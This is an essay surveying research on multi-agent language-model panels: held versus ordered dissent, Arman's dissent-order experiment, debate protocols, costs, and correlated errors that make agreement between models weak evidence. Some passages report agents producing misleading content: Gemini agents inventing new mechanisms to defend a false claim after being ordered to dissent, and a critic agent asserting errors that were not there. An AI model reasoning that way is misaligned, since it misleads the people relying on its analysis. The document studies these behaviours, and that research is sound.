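The Church sought held dissent when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, inviting Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth guesses that he still improved the scrutiny of the evidence.

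### What a model can hold

We can use the word "held" about language models without settling whether they have beliefs. A designer can ask an agent the question separately, without telling it to object or showing it the other answers. If it gives the same answer when asked several times in different wordings, the answer is stable enough to count as the agent's own. Carro and colleagues used a test like this to establish which side of a moral question each model favoured.

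One answer isn't enough, because copies of a single model can disagree by chance. Suppose a model recommends splitting the shop's program 80% of the time and keeping it whole 20% of the time. If five copies answer separately, they will disagree about two thirds of the time. If only one copy favours keeping the program whole, it isn't obeying an order, so its dissent is held in a weak sense. But it has no different view of the question from the other four, and on another run it would probably join them. The split reflects one model's uncertainty, which the designer could have measured more easily by asking the model repeatedly and counting its answers.

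Personas complicate the distinction between assigned and held dissent. An agent told to be a security engineer has been told what to look at, but not to object, and it may well approve the plan. If it finds a fault, its dissent is held, even though that dissent depends on the prompt. When an agent told to be a sceptic objects, like the Council's Socrates, its dissent is much closer to assigned.

### One model with several personas, or several models

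Paying several companies for their models is necessary only if different models produce more real disagreement than personas on a single model do. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) compared the two approaches in 120 simulated policy discussions, half about child welfare and half about housing. In each discussion, three agents each argued for a different one of three options. Seven others then read the whole debate and ranked the options, each according to an assigned value, such as security or simplicity. They never saw one another's rankings, so they couldn't have agreed by copying.

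In 50 of the discussions, every agent was a copy of the same small model, Mistral-7B. In the other 70, the seven evaluators used seven different small models. Sela measured how many evaluators gave the most popular option as their first choice, on a scale where an even split would be 0 and unanimity is 100%. If m is the number of first-choice votes for that option, the values that Sela lists follow the formula

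concentration = (m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

With different models, concentration fell from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. These drops are less dramatic than they sound, because using different models moved only about one vote in seven. The most popular option went from an average of 5.6 votes out of seven to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing.

That vote mattered on housing but hardly at all on child welfare. On housing, the single-model panels chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs, while the mixed panels chose rent control in 15 of 35, public housing in 12 and deregulation in three, with five ties. On child welfare, the single-model panels chose intensive support for families in every run, and the mixed panels chose it in 32 of 35, even though they recorded more dissent.

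The comparison has some weaknesses. Mistral-7B was the only model Sela tried on its own, and copies of another model might have disagreed more. In the mixed panels, the agents arguing for the options also used different models, so the evaluators weren't all reading equally good arguments. Sela also chose each evaluator's model because it seemed to suit the assigned value, which may have strengthened the effect.

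Some of the extra disagreement also came from poor role-playing. Three evaluators were assigned the same value, security, but ran on different models. One consistently favoured established methods, as its instructions implied, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge how faithfully the evaluators argued from their values. Where two values ought to conflict, both evaluators argued faithfully only about half the time. This may not matter to a designer who wants held dissent, since a model that ignores its persona may be showing its own leaning. But it is a problem for someone who wants to know what a person concerned with security would say, because the simulation is inaccurate.

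Sela also found that these small models couldn't consider an objection and reject it. In an earlier version, they saw one another's criticisms and switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, even if none of them had chosen it before. When they reread their own reasoning instead, none changed its vote in ten runs. A model like this may start with a different answer, but it won't defend it for long.

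Neither of Sela's questions had a right answer, so a wider spread of votes can't count as greater accuracy. Sela cites work by Fang and colleagues in which mixing models did not reduce convergence on questions that do have right answers. Sela's explanation is that when a question has a right answer, the evidence leads different models to it, while on questions of value they agree mainly because of shared training biases. That is possible, but different models can also converge on the same wrong answer.

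### Keeping some of the disagreement

Diversity at the start is of little use if the procedure then removes it. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) tested a way to preserve it by letting agents discuss a problem together and then act separately. In their main experiment, agents controlled drones responding to disasters on a grid of 100 squares. Under one rule, the agents voted and every drone went to the winning square. Under the other, each agent read the discussion and chose its own square.

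Drones whose agents chose for themselves reached 95% of the active disasters, compared with 68% under the vote. But the vote sent every drone to the same place, which is obviously a bad way to deal with several fires, so it was very likely to do worse. A panel that must recommend one software design cannot act on several choices at once, as the drones could by going to different squares.

When the agents chose separately, they reached 92% of the disasters if they all had the same role and 97% if they had two or three different roles, such as medical aid and delivering supplies. All the agents in these runs used the same model, so personas can improve results when the work needs dividing up. But most of the improvement over the vote came from letting agents choose separately.

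Wu and Ito also found that moderate disagreement worked best. Coverage was lowest when all the drones made the same choice, peaked when their choices were on average about two to three and a half squares from the most popular one, and fell again beyond that. Mixing models gave no extra benefit. A team that combined GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 96%, compared with 97.5% for a team using only GPT-4o and 95% for one using only GPT-4o-mini. Two models from the same company are a weak test of diversity, but the result shows that replacing some good agents with worse ones can lower performance more than the added variety raises it.

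For a panel that must give one answer, the closest equivalent is to let the agents discuss the question and then record each agent's final answer separately, without asking them to agree. A vote over those answers can still produce a single recommendation, and the reader can see how much disagreement remained after the discussion.

### Building disagreement in before the discussion

All this is a good reason to choose agents that are likely to disagree instead of ordering agents to disagree later. In the pilot experiment, groups that had to pool their information did best when one member had the right answer before anyone spoke. Ordering an agent to dissent can't create that advantage once everyone has settled on the same wrong answer. An agent that reached a different conclusion by itself also already has reasons for it, which an agent ordered to disagree would have to find. And the panel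 can learn something when a dissenter that could have held its ground is persuaded, but not when an assigned dissenter returns to a majority view it had held all along.

Built-in disagreement also needs no trigger. Different models will usually agree on an easy question, and the panel can then stop. They are more likely to split on a hard one, where an argument might help. A quota triggered by agreement tends to prompt dissent on easy questions instead of hard ones. Wan and colleagues' results also favour built-in disagreement, since mixing models from different companies preserved more of the critical facts than telling agents to be stubborn did.

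The main reply is that different models may make the same mistakes. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and research on how often their errors coincide gives good reason to worry. If every model on the panel has learned the same false claim, the first answers will be unanimous and there will be no held dissent to preserve. The panel will then produce an objection only if one of its agents is ordered to object, even though that agent has just made the same mistake.

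A designer can combine the two approaches. When a panel is unanimous, the coordinator could ask a model that hasn't taken part, without revealing the panel's answer. If that model gives a different answer, the panel has some held dissent to consider. If it gives the same answer, the coordinator can still order an objection, and the panel will know that none of the models consulted holds that objection.

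## What happens when model panels are ordered to dissent

Nobody appears to have published a test of the Council of High Intelligence's quota. The closest experiment is in Arman (2026), *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, where software ordered the whole panel to object whenever the agents' replies became too alike. The order made panels much more likely to abandon a false claim with one model, but made no difference with another.

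### Ordering dissent when replies become too alike

Arman gave panels of five agents a false claim to discuss as though it were settled. One claim was that eating only lemons can cure every form of cancer, and another was that Napoleon was abnormally short and that this drove his military campaigns. The agents on a panel were copies of the same model, and in each round they replied at the same time, after reading everything from the earlier rounds. After four rounds, the software inserted a correction, such as that cancer specialists confirm lemons are not a cure. The discussion could then continue for up to six more rounds.

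A panel counted as recovered if, in any of those later rounds, its replies contained at least two keywords for the topic and a separate model judged that the panel had accepted the correction. Each condition had 310 discussions, ten for each of 31 false claims.

To decide when to order dissent, the software converted each round's five replies into embeddings and calculated

coherence index = 1 / (mean squared distance of the replies from their average)

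The index rises as the replies become more alike. A mean squared distance of 0.08, for example, gives an index of 12.5. A sudden rise in the index could trigger an order to dissent. If the index was 12, 12.5 and 13 in the last three rounds, the average is 12.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so a new value of 14 is three standard deviations above the average. That would trigger an order on panels running gpt-4o-mini, where the limit was two standard deviations, but not on panels running gemini-2.5-flash, where Arman raised the limit to four because the lower one produced too many orders. A very high index could also trigger an order without a sudden rise.

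The order applied only to the next round. Every agent received a message that the group was agreeing too quickly and that each member had to name one distinct flaw, blind spot or counterfactual. The message ended, "Dissent is mandatory for this turn." The Council's agreement check, by contrast, sends its prompt to only two members.

| Share of panels that recovered | gpt-4o-mini | gemini-2.5-flash |
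|---|---|---|
| No order | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Order when replies became too alike | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Same order at random times, about once per discussion | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Same order at random times, slightly less often | 52.9% | not tested |
| Five fixed personas, no order | 35.8% | not tested |

The gain with gpt-4o-mini is too large to be chance. When Arman paired the discussions by claim and run, 84 recovered only with the triggered order and 29 only without it. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the trigger's timing matters. Randomly timed orders raised recovery by 13.5 points, and the further four points from the trigger could easily be luck.

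The best number of orders to dissent is still unknown. With gpt-4o-mini, recovery rose from 52.9% at 0.87 orders per discussion to 61.6% at 1.19. But Arman also varied the trigger's sensitivity in a smaller test, with 62 discussions at each setting, and the most sensitive setting produced 1.55 orders per discussion and the lowest recovery rate, 53%. The other three settings had rates between 56% and 60%. The differences among the four settings are small enough to be chance.

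### New arguments for the same false claim

The Gemini agents' replies became less alike in the round after the order to dissent, as did the GPT agents' replies. Part of that change would probably have happened anyway, because the software gave the order when replies were unusually similar, and unusual values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Even so, the Gemini agents clearly produced objections when ordered to.

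Arman had a model sort 160 of the replies that agents wrote just after an order to dissent. Of the GPT replies, 49% conceded that the claim was false, 24% kept the claim but gave a new explanation for it, and 27% did neither. Of the Gemini replies, 2% conceded and 94% kept the claim with a new explanation. In the discussion about lemons, the Gemini agents all concluded that lemons cure cancer but disagreed about whether they do so through acidity, through alkalinity, or by making cells break down their own parts.

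An agent can obey an order to name a flaw by criticising one explanation and supplying another, while still accepting the false premise. The Council's standing minimum has the same gap, because two distinct objections can both accept that premise. Arman's trigger couldn't detect the problem either. After the correction, the coherence index correlated only weakly (−0.23 to 0.13) with whether a panel accepted or defended the false claim. A designer who monitored only the variety of the replies would have concluded that the order had worked on Gemini.

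More recent models also change their wording much more readily than their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave 50 political and social questions to panels of two or three agents, using GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each reply, the agent received an instruction to seek common ground, stay neutral or stress-test the other agent's position. Depending on the panel, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground and 10% to 19% when told to stress-test. Yet agents in two-agent panels switched answers in only about 5% of turns. In panels of either size, an agent's last answer matched its first in more than 92% of comparisons.

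These were opinion questions, so an agent that kept its answer hadn't made a mistake. Criticism could still weaken its support for its own argument. When another agent pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier argument fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, although its answer stayed the same. When an agent strongly agreed with a partner's mild disagreement, it changed its answer in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. A coordinator can therefore learn more from how agents respond to an objection than from how strongly another agent states it.

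Varied reasons aren't evidence against a conclusion. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that all correctly recommended atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but explained its action in three incompatible ways. Wang and Yang's remedy was to make agents support every claim and every disagreement with a named medical fact, and say whether they agreed with, disagreed with or extended a specific claim by another agent. On one set of exam questions, this raised the similarity of the agents' reasoning from 0.84 to 0.91 during the debate, while in an ordinary debate it fell from 0.80 to 0.79. Similar reasoning can still be wrong, but a dissent order with the same requirements might make it harder for agents to replace one invented mechanism with another.

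### What Arman's experiment leaves open

Every panel in the experiment discussed a false claim, so an order to find a flaw in the consensus always pushed the agents toward the right answer. The experiment therefore couldn't measure what happens when a panel that is already right gets the order. The results for gpt-4o-mini weakly suggest that the order can do harm. It helped most with claims that panels otherwise struggled to reject, but on a few claims that they usually rejected anyway, including one about pennies and one about bats, panels recovered slightly less often with the order.

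The panels had also received the right answer. Arman looked more closely at one run of each claim. Without the order to dissent, 15 of the 31 GPT panels recovered in the round when the correction arrived, and one recovered later. With it, 15 recovered immediately and six later. In this small sample, the whole gain came from panels that read the correction, did not accept it at first, and then accepted it between the eighth and tenth rounds.

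This is useful evidence about one form of premature consensus, in which agents have a fact but don't use it. It doesn't show that the order to dissent helps a panel find a mistake that nobody has pointed out. For example, nobody would have told the online shop's agents that one overworked manager was delaying every release.

The main measure counted a panel as recovered after only one good round, so the recoveries may not have lasted. Arman also tried a stricter rule on the same 31 claims, requiring two good rounds in a row. By that rule, 13 GPT panels recovered with the order and 12 without it, compared with 21 and 16 under the main rule. When an order moved a panel towards the correction, the movement usually faded within one or two rounds. A coordinator that called a vote straight after the order might get a different answer from one that let the discussion continue.

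Arman also didn't test what the agents would have answered outside the discussion. Gemini-2.5-flash probably wouldn't recommend lemons to a cancer patient who consulted it directly, so its agents may have been playing along with the topic. Before the correction, the Gemini panels firmly endorsed the false claims, while the GPT panels were close to neutral on average. Because the two models started from different positions, the experiment can't show whether Gemini was harder to persuade or just more willing to accept the premise of the exercise.

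Both models are old, and Arman warns against treating them as typical of all GPT and Gemini models. Current models might concede more readily, or they might write better arguments for keeping a false premise. The difference between the two models is a good reason to test a dissent order on the particular model a panel will use.

### Telling agents not to follow the majority

A designer can forbid agents to change their answers without a reason, instead of ordering them to object. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, warn each agent that others on the panel may be spreading wrong answers on purpose. The agent must set out its own reasoning, identify the other agents' errors and check whether it has made similar ones. It may not adopt an answer just because most agents favour it, and if it can't tell who is right, it must keep its own answer. The agent is still free to agree, so any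 dissent that remains is closer to a view it holds than to an objection it was ordered to make.

Cui and colleagues also replace the final vote with a score that covers every round. Each agent's first answer gets 20 points. In later rounds, an answer gains 20 points for each agent that keeps it and 30 for each that switches to it, and loses 25 for each that abandons it. The software halves these amounts in the first round of discussion and reduces them further after that, because agents are more likely to be copying one another by then.

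Suppose three of four agents first choose A and the fourth chooses B. After one round of discussion, one agent switches from A to B. A vote would now be tied, but the panel answers A because A has 67.5 points and B has 45. A starts with 60 points from the first answers, loses 12.5 for the agent that left and gains 20 for the two that stayed. B starts with 20 and gains 15 for its new supporter and 10 for its old one.

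Testing the prompt and the score separately shows which of them did the work. The table gives average accuracy after one round of discussion.

| | Final vote | Score across rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate prompt | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Prompt against following the majority | 55.7% | 64.4% |

The score added seven to nine points, and the prompt added two to three. On six of the eight tests, panels that voted were right about 63% of the time after two rounds with either prompt, so the instruction to resist the majority did little by itself. These are small tests of old models, with no more than 80 questions each, so four questions can account for a five-point gap on a single test.

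The prompt can also make agents find mistakes that aren't there. In one example from Cui and colleagues, the agents had to decode a simple cipher, and the right answer was "ENCRYPTED WORD". One agent decoded both words correctly. Another, instructed to say who was wrong and why, told it that the second word should also be "ENCRYPTED". The critic still chose the right option from the list, but a panel that read its reasoning would have learned something false. On some harder mathematics questions, weaker models had the opposite problem and held on to wrong answers.

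Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, got a similarly weak result by telling agents to assess earlier answers critically and propose new ones. On a yes-or-no reasoning test, accuracy rose by 1.1 points, which they don't regard as a reliable improvement. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when agents drafted their answers separately and then saw only one another's solutions from the previous round, with no further discussion.

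Critical prompts and limited communication made the agents' answers almost equally varied. Average similarity was 0.843 with critical prompts and 0.845 with limited communication, compared with 0.888 in an ordinary discussion, on a scale where 1 means identical. As with Arman's Gemini panels, variety alone wasn't enough. Agents that work separately may have reasoned differently, but those ordered to be critical may differ only because they have to write something new.

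### Raising and lowering agreement

In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues tested Liang and colleagues' tit-for-tat design, in which an "angel" agent answers the question and a "devil" agent disagrees. With GPT-3.5, the final answers were less accurate on average than the first agent's opening answers. Smit and colleagues attribute the drop to the devil agent, which had to disagree even when the angel was right.

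They then added an instruction to agree with the other agents a given percentage of the time. On 376 questions from American medical licensing exams, asking for more agreement improved the design's accuracy by about 15%. Among the methods they compared on the full set of medical questions, the design went from worst to best with a setting of 90%. An agent can't agree 90% of the time on a single question, so the number probably works as a hint about how readily to concede.

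On 50 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, the pattern reversed, and panels did better when the devil disagreed strongly. This makes sense because an agent that attacks the obvious answer is useful when that answer is wrong. A designer who doesn't know which kind of question the panel will get can't choose the right setting in advance. The best setting for GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4 but transferred poorly to Mixtral.

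Newer comparisons mostly favour cooperation. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that collaborative debate consistently beat adversarial debate, both on text and on tasks that included images. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied whether the prompts described the agents' relations with one another as positive or negative. In all six comparisons that used open-weight models, panels were more accurate when every relation was positive than when every relation was negative. Results for the GPT models were mixed.

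However, panels whose members were described as having positive relations were sometimes less accurate than panels given no description of relations. Some panels also agreed more often, but a smaller share of their agreements were right. Friendliness can therefore produce the kind of consensus that a dissent quota is meant to prevent, even where hostility produces worse answers.

### One round of dissent or a permanent dissenter

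Arman's results with fixed personas are relevant to whether dissent should be temporary. The five agents kept their roles throughout the discussion: one was conventional, one was sceptical and contrarian, one focused on empirical evidence, one supplied historical context, and one combined the others' views. These panels recovered 35.8% of the time, eight percentage points less often than panels without personas. Arman connects this with a principle from research on human groups, that temporary diversity helps a group and permanent diversity harms it.

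The comparison does not fully support that reading. Only one of the five personas was a contrarian, and another was told to speak for the mainstream, while the temporary order made all five agents object. So the two conditions differed in who dissented and what the prompts asked for, as well as in how long the instructions lasted. A fairer test would give the same order to the same agents, for one round on some panels and for every round on others.

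*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) tests a procedure with a permanent dissenter. Four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash discuss a problem. One frames it, one explores possibilities, one challenges the others and one combines their ideas. Their output includes a decision, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the question. Another model graded the answers out of 10 on 45 tasks, including software design and public policy.

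The procedure produced a minority report in 98% of discussions, while simpler methods never did. But the software writes the report as a standard step, so the figure mainly shows that this step worked, not that an agent still disagreed each time. Prakash also warns that even a designated challenger may soften its objections over several rounds.

On five routine tasks with clear answers, the agents invented tensions, and the procedure scored 5.39, compared with 7.88 for a single agent. On five hidden-profile tasks, where discussion can help most, the procedure scored 9.56 and the single agent 9.25, a small but statistically significant advantage. It is hard to credit the challenger for this, though. When Prakash removed all four special roles and tested the procedure on 25 tasks, it averaged 8.61, compared with 8.24 for the full version on all 45, a difference that could be due to chance.

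Dissent can also come too late. Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents a panel's final answer and asked whether they wanted to change it. The changes did not improve the answers overall, and on two reasoning tests they made about 3% of the challenged answers worse. Agents that could read the whole discussion were less likely to object than agents that saw only the answer. On the yes-or-no reasoning questions, the rate of objection fell by 60%. A coordinator that waits until the end to ask for dissent is therefore asking agents that are less likely to object because they have read the discussion. Arman's late orders to dissent helped GPT panels, but those panels had recently received new evidence that contradicted their consensus.

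The start of the discussion looks like a better place to intervene. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logical puzzles, found that the accuracy of the first answers was the strongest predictor of final accuracy. Moderate variety among the first answers also helped, while extra rounds of debate made no clear difference. Mansuri and colleagues found that panels gained more from discussion when agents were told from the outset not to withhold dissent. This instruction doesn't require anyone to invent an objection.

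### What ordered dissent costs

Once a panel is running, a single round of ordered dissent takes little extra computation. In Arman's experiment, the agents would have replied in that round anyway, so the order only added a few sentences for them to read. The Council's prompts take slightly more computation because the agents have to write extra replies. Permanent roles and formal debates take much more, as does running the panel itself.

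Prakash counted the tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The table shows the average count for each task alongside the average grade.

| Method | Tokens per task | Grade out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3,809 | 8.84 |
| Unstructured debate among four agents | 9,458 | 7.75 |
| Four separate answers, with a judge choosing the best | 31,987 | 8.78 |
| Prakash's full procedure | 237,565 | 8.24 |

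The full procedure used about 62 times as many tokens as the single agent and got a lower grade. Two other models graded a sample of 20 answers and also rated the single agent higher. The extra structure did help at least on non-routine tasks, where the full procedure scored 0.95 points higher than an unstructured debate. Someone who needs a record of objections for an auditor might still use the full procedure, but Prakash's results suggest that a single agent is the better choice for getting the best answer.

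*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) also found little benefit from formal debate. Five small models each drafted an answer to a question. In the simplest method, GPT-4o read the five drafts and chose the best. In the most elaborate, an agent defended each draft through opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments before GPT-4o chose. Across 270 questions, the simplest method gave the best answer of the four methods tested 82.5% of the time, and the debate did so 13.8% of the time. The debate used about two and a half times as many tokens. Even when the drafts disagreed most, which is when debate should help most, its answer was best only 15% of the time.

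The gap is probably exaggerated, because GPT-4o chose the draft under the simple method and then judged which method had won, so it was partly grading its own choice. When Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated the grading, it agreed with GPT-4o on 68% of the comparisons. The models that wrote the drafts were also weak by current standards. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that assigning agents to defend positions they didn't choose helps a judge pick the right answer.

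One round of ordered dissent is easy enough to try for someone who already runs a panel, as long as they check whether the agents concede anything or only find new arguments for the same conclusion. Someone considering a panel as a way to get objections should try a single agent first. In Prakash's tests, the single agent's answers averaged 7.3 objections, compared with 3.8 for the panel with a permanent challenger, and the grader also rated the single agent higher for identifying risks.

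## What agreement between models is evidence of

Agreement between agents is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the agents would have been less likely to agree on it if it were wrong. Suppose a reader thinks a contract is as likely to be valid as not, and five agents all call it valid. If the agents unanimously say "valid" for 60% of valid contracts and 1% of invalid ones, the reader should now be 98% sure that this contract is valid. If the rate for invalid contracts is 50% instead, the reader should be only 55% sure. The two panels look identical, because a transcript doesn't show how often the agents agree on mistakes.

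### The case for trusting agreement

One argument for trusting agreement is Condorcet's jury theorem. If panel members judge independently and are each right more than half the time, a larger panel has a more reliable majority. If they are each right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less reliable, so the best panel has one member.

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to a single model. In their method, self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is used, which is often more accurate than a single try. Other designers also treated the amount of agreement as a measure of confidence. Their software accepts the result if 45 of 50 answers match, but might pass the question to a stronger model if only 20 do.

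*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this second use. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants put questions to models in the GPT-4.1 family, 50 times each, and collected 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Answers with more agreement were more often right in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, but the relationship was weak. Rank correlations were between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Strong agreement made little difference on the science questions, as the table shows.

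| Model | Most common answer wrong, all questions | Most common answer wrong, when at least 80% of answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of its answers matched, and the matching answer was wrong nearly half the time. The three models are old, but Ding found something similar in a smaller check on Claude models, with 48 questions and ten answers to each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of the questions where it reached 80% agreement.

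Fifty matching answers may partly reflect where an option appears in the list rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of them. Both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation, stopping once the answers had settled used 60% fewer samples without causing more mistakes. Early agreement predicted the model's later answers well, even when those answers were wrong.

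Agreement between models from different companies is stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among one model's repeated answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had Qwen3-235B answer each question 12 times and compared two ways of choosing among its answers. One took the most common answer, and the other took the answer favoured by a panel of four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5), each of which had solved the problem separately.

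The panel chose the right answer more often than picking the most common answer did on all seven tests. On 674 olympiad problems, it was right on 72.6%, compared with 65.4% for the most common answer. The gain on GPQA was small enough to be chance. The largest gain, from 37% to 57% on one year's AIME, was six problems out of 30. The panel was right on only 36% of GPQA questions and 46% of MMLU-Pro questions, which is surprisingly low for these models and may indicate a problem with the prompts or the grading.

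Unanimity in a large and varied group can be quite reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. All 15 were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five, so when every model chose the same option, that option was right at least 95% of the time. The best model was right on 91% of all the questions and the average model on 75%. Many of the 95 were presumably easy, but the agreement is still informative to a reader who doesn't know which questions are easy.

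### When one opinion depends on another

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. He warns that the number of experts on each side may mean little if their opinions aren't independent. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the question by polling the followers.

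Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a reader initially considers yes and no equally likely. When the agent says yes, the odds that yes is right become 4 to 1. If an independent agent with the same accuracy also says yes, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. If the second agent copies the first, it would say yes whether the first was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 no matter how many more agents copy the answer.

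Most dependence is partial. A second agent that reads the first agent's answer might agree with every right answer and three quarters of the wrong ones. Its agreement would then raise the odds that the answer is right to 5.3 to 1, or 84%. That improves on one agent, but by much less than an independent opinion would.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that an opinion that depends on someone else's is always worthless. One reason to think he is right is that choosing whom to follow can take judgement. If an agent copies only agents with good track records, its choice to copy one is some evidence that the copied agent is reliable. On most panels, however, agents see all the other answers and have no track records to go by.

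Agents that change their answers during a discussion are not answering independently. Having them answer separately in the first round prevents copying, but it doesn't remove mistakes they all learned in training.

### A panel that falls for the same traps

A small example shows how shared mistakes affect a vote. Five agents answer yes-or-no questions without seeing one another's answers. On 90% of the questions, each agent is right with probability 0.9. The other 10% are trap questions, on which each agent is right with probability only 0.1, perhaps because of a popular misconception. Within each kind of question, the agents' answers are independent.

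Overall, each agent is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The table compares this panel with one whose agents are equally accurate but make their mistakes independently.

| Vote | Share of questions, panel with traps | Majority wrong, panel with traps | Majority wrong, independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 59% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 4 to 1 | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 to 2 | 8% | 18% | 18% |

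When at least four of the five agents agree, the panel with traps is wrong about 10% of the time and the independent panel about 0.6%. Agreement is still evidence of a correct answer in the panel with traps, because a single agent is wrong 18% of the time. But a unanimous vote there is no more reliable than a vote of four to one. If four agents agree on a wrong answer, the question is almost certainly a trap, and the fifth agent usually makes the same mistake on a trap question.

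Most of this panel's mistakes come with strong agreement. In 10,000 questions, the majority would be wrong about 1,068 times, and at least four agents would agree in about 923 of those cases, or 86%. Agreement can still be a good sign, because at least four agents agree on 92% of all questions, including most of those the panel gets right.

Adding agents barely reduces the error rate. A panel of 11 would be wrong on 10.0% of questions, compared with 10.7% for the panel of five, because a larger panel is even more likely to choose the wrong answer on trap questions. With independent agents of the same accuracy, the error rate would keep falling towards zero as the panel grew.

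The example also shows why Condorcet's two assumptions, competence and independence, are hard to satisfy together. Across all the questions, the agents are competent, but they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. When one is wrong, another is also wrong half the time, compared with 18% if their mistakes were unrelated. On the trap questions alone, the agents are independent but no longer meet the competence assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions are in fundamental tension.

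The 10% share of trap questions is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If 1% of questions were traps, strong agreement would be wrong only about 1% of the time. So the reliability of agreement between real models depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

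On the first leaderboard, Helm, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the second, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, wrong answers matched 42% of the time. Random choices there would match 13% of the time, because most questions had ten options. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

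Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all mistakes and the other two attract 15% each. If two models made their mistakes independently, they would still choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time when both were wrong (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), not far below Helm's 60%. Much of the matching could therefore come from how people write multiple-choice questions. That wouldn't make the panel's agreement more trustworthy, since the agents would still choose the same wrong answer.

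Models with different brand names may be the same model. On Helm, a Google model called text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but a match that close suggests they are connected. A designer who put both on a panel might in effect be counting one model's vote twice.

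Shared mistakes also affect a moderator that judges the agents' answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the results overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake.

Newer models also share mistakes, although the evidence is thinner. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on ten. Chance would produce about five matches, given how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 questions and matched on six, which could be luck.

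The figure was higher for Colombian law, where models that got one of the 305 questions wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the average model, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting doesn't help. Someone who doesn't know which model is best at Colombian law would do better to take the vote than to pick a model at random. With a few hundred questions with known answers, though, they could find the best model and use it alone, which would be cheaper and more accurate.

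### When the test is wrong

Some apparent mistakes by models are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions. Every pair of models chose the same wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer, but in six of those, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was right.

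In those six cases, the models' near-unanimous answer was a better guide than the answer key. Bradley regards them as exceptional, and he found them by looking for the most extreme agreement. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and on most of these their wrong answers varied more.

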